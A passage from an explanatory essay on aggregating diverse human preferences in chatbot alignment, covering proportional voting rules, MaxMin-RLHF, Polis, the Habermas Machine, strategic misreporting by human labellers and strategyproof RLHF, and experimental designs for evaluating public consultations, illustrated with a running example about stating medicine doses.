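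Proportional approval voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in the nineteenth century, always meets the stronger standard. Each voter gives a constitution one point for the first principle in it that she approves, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The majority's seventh principle adds 70/7 = 10 points, and so does the minority's third (30/3). Replacing that third principle with an eighth for the majority would lose 10 points and gain only 8.75. Finding the highest-scoring constitution takes too long when the list is large. A shortcut that Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s fills one place at a time, but it can leave a large enough group with nothing.

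Both standards protect people less than their names suggest. Suppose ten people approve Ana's principle about medicine doses, and one of them also approves a principle that wins a place. That one person's approval meets the standard for all ten, so the constitution can leave Ana's principle out. Groups of fewer than ten have no claim. If one voter in a hundred has epilepsy, the constitution would need 100 places before those voters could count on getting a place.

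Principles, unlike seats on a committee, can also conflict, so a minority whose principles win three of the ten places is not guaranteed three tenths of the influence over the model's behaviour. For example, "state doses plainly" and "refer questions about doses to a pharmacist" could both win places, and the model would still have to choose between them whenever someone asked about a dose.

### Giving each reply a share of the time

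A developer can't divide a single reply into ten places, but it can train a chatbot to vary its replies. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group people by their favourite reply and compare each group's size with how often the chatbot gives that reply. If a share w of people put a reply first, and the chatbot gives it with probability π, population-proportional alignment requires

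π / w ≥ α

for every reply, where α is above 0 and at most 1. When α is 1, every group gets its full share. RLHF and Nash learning can't guarantee any value of α, because both can give all the probability to one reply even when opinion is almost evenly divided.

Picking a person at random and giving their favourite reply would make α equal to 1. But comparisons between pairs of replies don't always reveal people's favourites, so Kim and colleagues calculate a ceiling on the share of people who like each reply best. The ceiling is the lowest share of people who choose the reply in any of its comparisons, because people who like a reply best choose it every time. The chatbot gives each reply with a probability equal to its ceiling divided by the sum of all the ceilings.

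In the earlier 55–45 example, this produces exactly 55% referrals and 45% plain doses. The method is less exact when opinion splits three ways. Suppose 40 of 100 people want the referral, 30 want the plain dose and 30 want the dose after warnings. The 60 who want a dose prefer either form of it to a referral, and the other 40 are evenly divided about which form is better.

| Reply | People who put it first | Ceiling | How often the chatbot gives it |
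|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 40% | 40% | 28.6% |
| Plain dose | 30% | 50% | 35.7% |
| Dose after warnings | 30% | 50% | 35.7% |

People who want the referral get 71% of their share, which is also the method's guarantee (1 divided by the sum of the ceilings, or 1/1.4). The method falls short of a full share because the comparisons would look identical if 50 people put the plain dose first and only 10 put the dose after warnings first. A developer can calculate the guarantee from its own data but can't always make it high. With M possible replies, no method that relies on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all cases, which is a tenth for 20 replies.

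Proportionality also makes the average choice less popular. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method's choices beat a random film in 60% of comparisons, against 78% for RLHF. But the worst-served group got 49% of its share, compared with none under RLHF. The gain was much smaller when Kim and colleagues trained a language model on simulated preferences about expertise: the worst-served group got 14% of its share, compared with 13% under direct preference optimization.

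A lottery gives each group its share of the replies, but nobody can rely on its answers. If the chatbot states doses 30% of the time, Ana, who needs an answer, gets a referral on seven Sundays out of ten, and people who think doses are dangerous see them on the other three.

### Winning some comparisons and losing others

A minority could still get its way in some cases under a consistent rule. Baharav and colleagues study linear rules, which rank options by a weighted sum of their features, and look for one set of weights that treats every type of voter proportionally. If a type makes up 30% of the population, it should agree with the ranking on at least 30% of pairs of options.

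The ordinary average of everyone's weights can fail badly. Each voter's weights can be drawn as an arrow. If 70% of voters point north and 30% point south, the average points north, and the southern voters disagree with how it ranks every pair. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to all the arrows. Here it lies 54° from north and 126° from south. On average, two rankings agree on a share of pairs equal to 1 − angle/180°, so the majority agrees with the angular mean's ranking of 70% of pairs and the minority with 30%.

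The angular mean provably gives every type of voter at least its share in the long run if options are equally likely to differ in every direction. It also did well in tests that broke this assumption. No fixed set of weights can guarantee proportionality within each small batch of options, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches grow.

In the north–south example, the arrow 54° from north points more to the east or west than to the north. The rule therefore gives the minority its share by relying heavily on a feature that neither side asked for. The minority would get more than its 30% if someone tossed a coin for each pair, since the tosses would match anyone's preferences about half the time.

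### Putting the worst-off group first

An earlier method, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), ignores the sizes of groups. It trains a separate reward model for each group, then repeatedly improves the chatbot for whichever group currently has the lowest average reward. It also penalises the chatbot for straying too far from its original behaviour.

Suppose the referral scores 0.9 with the majority and 0.1 with the minority, the plain dose scores 0.3 with the majority and 1 with the minority, and the dose after warnings scores 0.5 and 0.6. MaxMin-RLHF selects the dose after warnings, because its lower score, 0.5, is higher than the lower score of either other option. If the majority had 70 people and the minority 30, an average weighted by group size would select the referral. MaxMin-RLHF would still select the dose after warnings if the minority were one person in a hundred.

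If nobody has labelled the groups, the method infers them from annotators' choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In one test, this correctly sorted 60 simulated users into two groups within four rounds. The developer still has to decide how many groups to look for.

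Chakraborty and colleagues found that a single reward model can predict a minority's choices poorly. When two simulated groups were equal in size, the model predicted one group's choices correctly 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Across three pairs of groups, chatbots trained on such lopsided data beat the original model only about 45% of the time by the minority's standards. Chatbots trained with MaxMin-RLHF did so 56–60% of the time, and the majority did no worse. These tests used 50 questions, and GPT-4 played both the annotators and the judge.

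In another experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. A review can easily be both, so this is an easier test than Ana's disagreement with people who don't want the chatbot to state doses at all.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that the method serves a minority group poorly when the group supplies less than about 20% of the data, because it provides too few comparisons to train a reliable reward model. Their alternative uses everyone's data to learn features that all groups care about, and uses each group's own data only to learn how much weight that group gives those features. This raised win rates by up to 20%, but it can help only to the extent that the groups care about the same things.

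Even with perfect data, MaxMin-RLHF has to compare one group's scores with another's. If almost nothing pleased one group, training would keep prioritizing that group's scores, no matter how small the group was or how much the others lost.

### A veto for each group

Polis, the platform that Anthropic used for its public constitution in 2023, looks for statements that every opinion group tends to accept. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, Polis calculates

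(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups. The added numbers set a group's score at one half when nobody in it has voted yet. The table applies the formula to two invented statements and groups of 70 and 30 people.

| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in the larger group | 70 of 70 | 46 of 70 |
| Agree in the smaller group | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
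| Agree overall | 70 | 66 |
| Score with two groups | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Score if everyone is in one group | 0.70 | 0.66 |

X has more supporters, but the smaller group's opposition gives it a very low score. This helps a minority block what it dislikes, but not get what it wants. In the ten-principle example, each of the majority's principles would score 0.03 and each of the minority's 0.01. If Polis chose only from those twenty statements, the majority's would still rank highest. Any bland statement that both groups accepted would score higher than all of them. Ana's wish for plain doses would score badly under a measure like this unless the other groups shared it.

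The last row shows that the winner can depend on how Polis draws the groups. Polis uses k-means, a standard method of grouping people whose answers are similar, and chooses the number of groups by how well separated they are. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no one right way to do this.

### Writing a statement that everyone can accept

Polis can pick only from statements that somebody has submitted. The Habermas Machine, built mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, writes new ones. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting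 age to 16. The procedure had five steps:

1. About five people each wrote a short opinion in private.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule under which near-identical drafts don't split the vote. It used this simulated election to select the statements that people saw.
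4. The participants ranked these statements themselves, and each wrote a criticism of the winner.
5. The system produced revised statements, the participants ranked those, and then they chose between the original winner and the revised one.

In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and wrote a competing statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals, and their statements did not go through a round of criticism. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the machine writes well than that it protects minorities better than a person would.

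Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight minority opinions had in group statements, using software to place each opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the criticisms. The measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in the positions people reported.

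Participants' own views, however, tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. The minority therefore gained influence over the text but tended to lose supporters. Good arguments or a wish to fit in could explain the shift in views.

The team repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and found similar endorsement and a similar increase in agreement. A test by other researchers, with professional mediators, would be more informative. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that a developer can change the rule in the simulated election to give minorities more weight. In a predecessor of the system, researchers explored a range of such rules, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant.

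High endorsement can hide several problems. If four people rate a statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth rates it 2, the average is 6, the same as if all five had rated it 6. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a group might unanimously endorse a mistake. And people can agree on a text because it is vague, as Ana and her opponents might agree on "take care with doses".

Some critics object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a discussion. Tessler and colleagues accept that private exchanges with a machine lose some of the benefits of meeting in person, but reply that a group statement can record a range of opinions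 rather than a single view.

Organisers could also publish several statements. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents people's written opinions proportionally. One of those statements could then express Ana's view, though somebody would still have to decide what the chatbot does.

### Who decides what counts as a group?

Ana could be placed in an opinion group with people who share her politics but not her need for information about doses. If most of them favour a referral, Polis counts her group as supporting it. Grouping people by medical condition would avoid this, but people with epilepsy also disagree among themselves. A place reserved for a group can also serve its more powerful members, as the women's projects in Olken's villages may have done.

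Justified representation has an advantage here because nobody has to define the groups in advance. Any ten people who approve the same principle count as a group, even if they have nothing else in common. But the principle has to be on the list, so whoever writes the list has power over which groups can form. Mushkani recommends that developers keep records of dissent and neutral answers, explain why they chose their categories, and give the people affected a way to get those categories revised. These steps seem a sensible minimum for any of these methods, since the people a category misrepresents are often the first to notice.

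### Views that would harm other people

Suppose the 30 people in the minority want the chatbot to help landlords turn away tenants of a particular religion. Proportional approval voting would give them three places for such principles, just as it would give Ana's group three. The Habermas Machine has a similar weakness. Tessler and colleagues warn that it may write a harmful statement if given harmful opinions, and they vetted their questions to reduce the risk.

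The usual argument for proportionality is that everyone has an equal claim to shape the rules they live under. It is hard to use that argument to defend a share for people who want to deny others the same claim. An organiser therefore has good reason to exclude some proposals before the vote, as Anthropic and its partner did when they removed hateful statements from their public exercise.

Exclusion gives the organiser a lot of power, though. Someone worried about overdoses could call Ana's view harmful too. Organisers can limit this power by publishing their criteria before they see any proposals and letting people appeal. They can also ask whether a proposal would take something from identifiable people, as the landlords' rule would, or whether it carries uncertain risks that people could reasonably accept.

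### Can one chatbot be proportional?

A chatbot that always answers a question the same way can't be proportional on that question, because it either states the dose or doesn't. It can be proportional across many questions if the minority wins some of them, but it matters which ones. Ana would gain little if the chatbot followed her wishes on poetry and punctuation but the majority's on medicine.

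If users can choose in settings whether the chatbot states doses, Ana gets what she wants every time rather than only a share of the time, and people who prefer a referral still get one. The default still matters, because many people never change their settings and someone in a hurry may not find the right one. Separate models for different communities could achieve something similar, but they would cost more, and small communities might get worse models.

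Neither solution works when people disagree about what the chatbot should do for others. Many people who favour a referral may want it for everyone, because they fear a stranger will take an overdose. Giving Ana her own setting overrules them. Such disagreements, like the one over a landlord's letter to a tenant, need a common rule, and some people will lose.

### What a share cannot protect

Proportional shares depend on how many people hold a view, which is the wrong basis for protecting some interests. Suppose 70% of a panel votes that the chatbot should not give emergency advice about seizures, and 30% votes that it should. A chatbot that gives the advice three times in ten would be proportional, but someone could still die without it. If people have a right to urgent help, everyone has that right every time, including people in groups too small to get even one principle into a constitution.

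Rights can therefore protect people whom proportional rules do not, but they suit fewer questions. If people had a right to every answer they wanted, there would be nothing left to vote on, and developers would still have to decide between conflicting rights. Someone must also choose and enforce the rights, which raises the same difficulties as using rights as a standard for outcomes. Proportional rules are more useful where people can reasonably disagree and a loss is bearable.

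A developer could combine the two for medical questions. It could let a panel choose whether the chatbot states routine doses by default, and give outvoted users a setting to change that default. It could also commit in advance that no vote or setting will stop the chatbot from telling someone in danger to call an ambulance.

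## Can participants gain by misreporting their values?

The methods described so far treat people's answers as honest. Participants who understand how a developer will combine the answers may sometimes get a result they prefer by answering dishonestly.

In the earlier 55–45 example, 55 people rank a referral (A) first, a plain dose (B) second and a dose after warnings (C) last. The other 45, including Ana, rank them B, C, A. B wins under the Borda rule, which ordinary reward-model training follows. Now suppose 36 of the 55 pretend to like B least.

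| | Points if everyone is honest | Points if 36 people misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A: referral | 110 | 110 |
| B: plain dose | 145 | 109 |
| C: dose after warnings | 45 | 81 |

These 36 people already give A the most points they can, so they can help it only by lowering B's score. Each of them moves one point from B to C. If only 35 people did this, A and B would tie. In a reward model's training data, they would lie by choosing C whenever the developer showed them B and C together.

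The 36 participants need to know that ranking a reply lower reduces its score, that B is the reply A has to beat, and that C is too far behind to win. They don't need to know anyone's exact ranking, but they do need to expect enough others to misreport too, because one person acting alone would only reduce B's score to 144.

The plan can backfire. If all 55 misreport, A still wins, with 110 points to C's 100 and B's 90. But if 11 of the other 45 expect this and put C above B, C wins by 111 points to 110, and the majority gets the reply it likes least.

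Misreporting can make the result better or worse. With the utilities given earlier, replacing B with A lowers the average from 0.945 to 0.55 if the minority cares more, but raises it from 0.505 to 0.91 if the majority does. Either way, misreporting gives extra power to people who know the rule and can organise. It also makes the data inaccurate, since the developer would conclude that 36 people would rather read a page of warnings than a plain dose.

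### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the other participants do. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any voting rule is strategyproof. Their theorem covers rules that use people's rankings, and no chance, to pick a single winner. If at least three options can win, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always gives one particular person his or her favourite among the options that can win.

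"Manipulable" here means that one voter could gain by misreporting in at least one possible situation. The Borda rule is manipulable. For example, if 35 people have already ranked B last and the organiser breaks ties in B's favour, a 36th person can make A win by also ranking B last. The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise or how much voters gain by misreporting in them.

Participants can't gain by misreporting their values when a rule has only two possible winners, because a false vote can only help the option they like less. A developer could therefore ask people to choose only between A and B and expect honest answers, but someone would first have to remove any third option, C.

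Rules also differ in how much a manipulator needs to know. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters, giving them only partial information about how others would vote. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda rule easily, but not instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes. A manipulator with full information could gain quite a lot by manipulating instant runoff. The two most resistant of the eight methods tested always choose the option that beats every other head to head, if there is one. In the dose example, they would choose A if everyone voted honestly. The simulated elections were committee-sized, so the results may not apply to a survey of thousands.

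### Drawing a ballot from a hat

Gibbard later asked whether adding chance would help. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), he describes some strategyproof rules that he considers unattractive. One, now called random dictatorship, draws a ballot at random and chooses that voter's favourite. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule based on strict rankings is a lottery over rules of two types. One type depends on only one particular person's ballot, and the other can choose only between two fixed options. If there are at least three options, and the rule must never choose one that everybody ranks below another, it must be a lottery over dictators. If the rule must also never produce a lottery when another would be better for everyone, a single person must be dictator.

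Participants can't gain by lying under random dictatorship, because a ballot matters only if the organiser draws it, and then it alone decides the reply. Someone who lied would only risk getting a worse reply. In the dose example, random dictatorship chooses A with 55% probability and B with 45%.

Random dictatorship gives everyone the same chance of deciding, which makes it much fairer than an ordinary dictatorship. But as Brandt (2017) points out in *Rolling the Dice*, it can choose an option that most people oppose. It also satisfies fewer people on average than a majority vote between two options. If 55% of people prefer A and 45% prefer B, a majority vote gives 55% their favourite, while random dictatorship gives 50.5% theirs on average (0.55² + 0.45²).

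Random dictatorship ignores second choices, which can be a more serious problem. If 100 people each had a different favourite wording but all liked the same second choice almost as much, it would never choose that compromise.

Gibbard's result depends on a strict requirement. A rule fails if anyone could gain by lying under any utilities that fit their ranking, and Brandt notes that those utilities may be contrived and very unlikely. A less demanding test might allow more attractive rules, but the strict test probably leaves little room to reduce the role of chance. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, showed that a rule that respects unanimous wishes and limits the role of chance is manipulable or dictatorial.

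### Taking the median

Preventing gains from misreporting doesn't require chance if people's preferences fit a single line. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives an example in which one evaluator thinks a reply deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest 3 would produce an average of 5, but reporting 0 would lower the average to 4, closer to the 3 the evaluator wants. If the median were used instead, the result would be 6 either way, so reporting 0 wouldn't help.

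A participant can move the median only by reporting a position on the other side of it, which pushes it further from what they want. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that median rules are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked and people report only their favourite point. The organiser can add its own fixed ballots in advance, for example to favour caution, without giving anyone a reason to lie.

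The rankings in the dose example happen to fit a line with the plain dose in the middle. Fifty-five people have their favourite at the referral end, so the median favourite is the referral. Nobody can change this result by exaggerating, but the median doesn't reflect how much people care. Under the earlier utilities, where the minority cares more, choosing the referral instead of the plain dose lowers average utility by about 42%.

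Placing all the options on a single line also requires a strong assumption. Replies can differ in length, tone and caution at once, and someone may want a longer reply only if it is also friendlier. When preferences are linked like this, taking a separate median for each feature is no longer guaranteed to prevent manipulation.

### One strategic labeller

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to model training. In its setup, each of *k* labellers compares *n* pairs of replies picked by the developer. A labeller's utility from a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features, and the labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Strategic labellers can't change the pairs, but they can answer as though their weights were different. The developer wants the chatbot that gives labellers the highest average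 utility.

A labeller can gain by lying when the developer picks the reply with the highest total utility. In a small example, one labeller cares only about directness and another only about warnings. Reply A scores 0.5 on both features, while reply B scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on warnings. If both labellers answer honestly, A has a total utility of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer picks A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warnings as much as he likes directness, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the developer picks B. The lie raises his own utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other labeller's from 0.5 to 0.

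A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which puts the worst-off group first. The first labeller pretends to hate warnings, which makes him look like the person A would serve worst.

Misreporting can do almost unlimited damage. Suppose 99 labellers each give clarity a weight of 1, and reply A has 10 units of clarity. Reply B has none, but it contains 11 semicolons, which nobody cares about. The hundredth labeller slightly prefers B for some other reason, and answers as though semicolons had a weight of 99. The developer then calculates a total of 1,089 for B and 990 for A, so it chooses B, which is worth nothing to the other 99 labellers.

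This invented case follows the structure of the proof, which concerns a method that estimates each labeller's weights separately and then combines them. Under that method, a labeller who always chooses by semicolons appears to care intensely about them. One labeller in a hundred usually has much less effect when a developer pools everybody's comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF.

Full protection against misreporting can also greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* labellers, a strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/*k* of the best possible average utility, or 1% with 100 labellers. They show that a strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A dictator might choose a reply that the other 99 labellers consider worthless, even if all 100 like another reply almost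 as much as their favourites. Drawing the dictator at random doesn't avoid the loss, because everyone may have a different favourite but the same excellent second choice.

### A method that almost removes the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from his or her comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced those comparisons.
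3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, and repeat this for every plausible combination of weights.
4. Judge each possible chatbot by the combination that makes it look worst, and choose the chatbot that does best on this test.

With high probability, no labeller can gain more from lying than

c × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and c is an unspecified constant. κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the chatbot could behave. Giving everyone four times as many comparisons of the same kind halves the limit. Some incentive to misreport remains because errors in the estimates can turn a median weight from positive to negative.

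The chatbot's shortfall from the best average utility has two main parts, which grow roughly with √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Recruiting more labellers is not enough by itself to reduce the shortfall. Doubling the number of labellers (k) shrinks the first part by about 30% but doubles the second, unless each labeller also judges four times as many pairs (n).

The method avoids the 1/*k* limit by assuming that a developer can adjust every feature independently. The developer can then maximize each feature with a positive median weight and minimize the others, so participants gain nothing by exaggerating a weight. Real features are harder to separate. For example, adding warnings also makes a reply longer.

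The performance guarantee also relies on the median weight being close to the average, which may not be true when a minority cares a lot. Suppose 70 people assign a weight of −0.1 to stating the dose, and 30 people, including Ana, assign it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.23, which favours stating the dose, but the median is −0.1, so the method would avoid it. Using the median stops one labeller from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also stops people with an honest, urgent need from having more influence.

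### Limiting what a group can gain

Kim and colleagues, whose proportional method came up earlier, don't try to remove the incentive to lie. They limit how far a group can use it to become over-represented. If a share *w* of people have the same favourite reply, then however those people vote, the chatbot should give that reply with a probability of at most

γ × w + (1 − γ)

where γ is above 0 and at most 1. Kim and colleagues call this population-bounded manipulability. With γ = 1, a group can never get more than its share, and random dictatorship meets this standard. RLHF and Nash learning satisfy no version of it. Their own method guarantees γ = 1/2, so a group with 30% of the people might in theory get its way 65% of the time.

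The limit is often tighter in practice. In the earlier three-way example, the plain dose had 30 supporters out of 100, and the chatbot gave it 35.7% of the time. If those supporters falsely ranked the referral second, that share would rise to 41.7%, the most they could achieve. But the share for the referral, which they like least, would also rise, from 28.6% to 33.3%. If a referral is worth nothing to them, they gain from lying only if they value the dose after warnings less than about 56% as much as the plain dose.

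Kim and colleagues tested manipulation using 1,297 people's film rankings. A group that manipulated the result raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under one version of the researchers' own method, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

### Can ordinary training be strategyproof?

In a paper from August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF with pooled comparisons is strategyproof under certain conditions, which seems to contradict the dose example. Labellers must always choose the reply they prefer, their utilities must be weighted sums of features, and training must use the same mix of questions the chatbot will later face.

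The two results differ mainly in what the trained model does. In the dose example, the developer picks the highest-scoring of three replies, so a lie about B and C can decide whether A wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two replies at a time according to its predicted probabilities, instead of always taking the higher-scoring one. The overall effect on everyone's utility is the same as if the model copied a randomly chosen labeller each time. A labeller who lied about B and C would only make the model choose C over B more often. Commercial training pushes a chatbot towards high-scoring replies, so this result offers developers limited reassurance.

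Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a developer can hold a separate vote on each choice the system will face without giving participants a reason to misreport their values. Each vote counts only which side a person takes, so exaggerating has no effect. Their result allows more rules than Gibbard's theorem would because they assume that preferences have a particular mathematical form.

They find that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable utility in the worst case, which occurs when a few people care intensely and most others mildly prefer the opposite. On four real datasets, about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, it lost only a limited fraction of that utility. People in the kidney and food data mostly agreed about which considerations counted in favour of an option but differed in how much weight they gave them. Preventing manipulation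 may therefore sacrifice only a modest amount of utility on many questions, though Ana's problem looks similar to the worst case.

### Who would bother?

A paid annotator may never use the finished chatbot, and probably doesn't know how the company will combine the labels. Ordinary error seems a more pressing problem than deliberate misreporting. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) suggests that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common than strategic labelling. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators, who need not have lied on purpose, reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.

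Companies can also test the annotators they employ with questions that have known answers, and stop hiring people who fail. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that such checks are not feasible when a company learns from anonymous users. They also help little with questions about values, which have no answer key. Other researchers have designed payments that reward honest labels, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

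An open public exercise can attract people with much more at stake. An association of pharmacists, for instance, might want chatbots to refer more customers to its members. It could explain the voting rule to its members and tell them which option to rank last, which would solve the coordination problem that the 36 voters faced. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* mentions earlier work in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change a model's behaviour substantially. That would be difficult for scattered contractors but not for an organised group in a small consultation.

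People do bargain over their votes when the result matters to them. In the Indonesian village elections described earlier, one hamlet agreed to support another's project in return for help with a road later. We can't infer from villages how common such bargaining is in AI consultations. An and Du argue that labellers who understand the rule gain the power to shape the result, and they list protection against realistic coalitions as an open problem. Developers who publish the rule therefore make the process more accountable but also easier to exploit.

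An organised group may not need to lie to sway an open poll. If 500 pharmacists join and honestly say they prefer referrals, a strategyproof rule will count every one of them. It will also count fake accounts unless the organiser checks that each ballot comes from a different person.

### What the organiser controls

A strategyproof rule also doesn't stop the organiser from shaping the result. Suppose the organiser wants the plain dose, B, to win. It can leave out the referral and hold a majority vote between B and C, which B will win by 100 votes to 0. Everyone has voted honestly and nobody could have gained by lying, but 55 of the voters would have preferred a reply that wasn't on the list.

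The sample and the wording matter just as much, as the earlier examples of the epilepsy charity and of "forbid" and "allow" showed. Neither a random ballot nor a median corrects for an unrepresentative sample or the effects of wording. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly points out that a model trained on contractors' pooled labels doesn't follow society's preferences if the contractors don't represent society.

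Some axioms limit an organiser's power. Brandt describes one that requires the chances of the other options to stay the same when a near-copy of one option is added. Random dictatorship satisfies this axiom, so if the organiser adds a second version of the plain dose, the two versions share B's 45% and the referral keeps its 55%. But no rule for counting ballots can add options the organiser left out or people it didn't invite.

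Organisers could let participants add options, have an independent body draw the sample, and publish the questions early enough for people to object. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves power with whoever decides how much weight each participant receives. They point out that developers using ordinary RLHF make the same decision, but less visibly, when they choose whom to hire. Auditors who checked only for dishonest ballots would miss this decision.

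## How can an evaluation measure process and outcome separately?

A scheme that few people would want can get a perfect score on any one of the four measures. For example, an auditor who looked only for rules that nobody can cheat would have to approve a dictatorship.

A developer can score well on satisfaction by holding a friendly workshop and then publishing the rule it had already written. It can score well on stability by publishing that rule every year, whatever the panels say. It can also give every group a veto to protect minorities. If ten groups could each block a new rule, and each independently objected to a fifth of all proposals, only about 11% of proposals would pass (0.8¹⁰), so most of the developer's old rules would stay. Ana, the panellist with epilepsy, could stop any new rule that harmed her, but any other group could stop the chatbot from ever stating a medicine dose.

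Using all four measures together doesn't solve the problem. A developer could write a constitution by itself, include firm protections for minorities, and hold the friendly workshop anyway. Participants would go home satisfied, a second workshop would lead to the same text, and nobody could gain by lying. The constitution might even be good, but the public would have had no influence on it. An evaluation therefore also needs to measure influence and outcome quality without relying on how participants feel.

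### Varying voice and the model

A factorial experiment varies two things independently and compares every combination. Here the two things are whether people have a say and which model they use.

Suppose a developer has two versions of a chatbot. One follows the company's rule and refers questions about doses to a pharmacist, while the other follows a panel's rule and states the dose after asking the user's age and weight. The developer recruits 800 people and records which rule each of them prefers. A random half attend a workshop whose conclusions will go to the staff who write next year's rules, which gives them a real say in those rules but not in either current version. The other half spend the same time on an unrelated task. Then a random half of each group use the company's version for a week and the rest use the panel's. No participant knows who wrote the rules for the version they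 use. After the week, everyone rates their satisfaction from 0 to 100. The averages below are invented.

| | Company's version | Panel's version |
|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 50 | 56 |
| Workshop | 62 | 74 |

The workshop raised satisfaction by 12 points among people who used the company's version and by 18 among people who used the panel's, or 15 on average. Each comparison holds the chatbot fixed, so its behaviour can't explain the gain. The panel's version raised satisfaction by 6 points without the workshop and by 12 with it, or 9 on average. The interaction is the difference between the two workshop effects, or 6 points. Together, the workshop and the panel's version raised satisfaction by 24 points, compared with 18 if you add the effects each had alone.

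Without the experiment, a developer might have compared a company that consulted people but kept its old rule (62) with one that changed its rule without consulting anyone (56). If the panel's rule is better for patients, the worse chatbot would have scored higher on satisfaction. Random assignment avoids this mistake without the statistical controls that Olken needed to compare villages with similar projects.

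The interaction is the hardest of these effects to estimate. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is about 3.5 points for each average effect and 7 for the interaction, so the 6-point interaction could be due to chance. Estimating it as precisely as the average effects would take 3,200 people.

Fulay and colleagues used this kind of design when they varied whether people had an AI interview and whether they saw other people's views. Seeing those views raised trust less among people who had been interviewed than among people who had not, with an interaction of −0.53 standard deviations. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.95 to −0.11, so the true difference could be small. The interview was also not fully randomised. The researchers invited interviewees back a week later and recruited new people for the other groups, and people who return for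 a second session may be unusually keen. Both factors concerned the process and everyone lost, so the experiment could not compare the effect of voice with that of a better result.

A developer should also break its results down by what people wanted beforehand. If half of the 800 had wanted the chatbot to state doses, the panel's version might have raised their ratings by 30 points and lowered everyone else's by 12, for an average gain of 9. The workshop's effect on the people who disliked their version is especially useful, because it shows whether being heard makes an unwelcome rule easier to accept.

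Eight hundred users are enough to compare two chatbots, but the developer can learn little from them about panels in general, because only one panel wrote a rule and another might have written a worse one. To claim that panels write better rules than staff do, the developer would need several panels with different members and facilitators, and would have to treat each panel, rather than each user, as one observation.

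### Rating the behaviour blind

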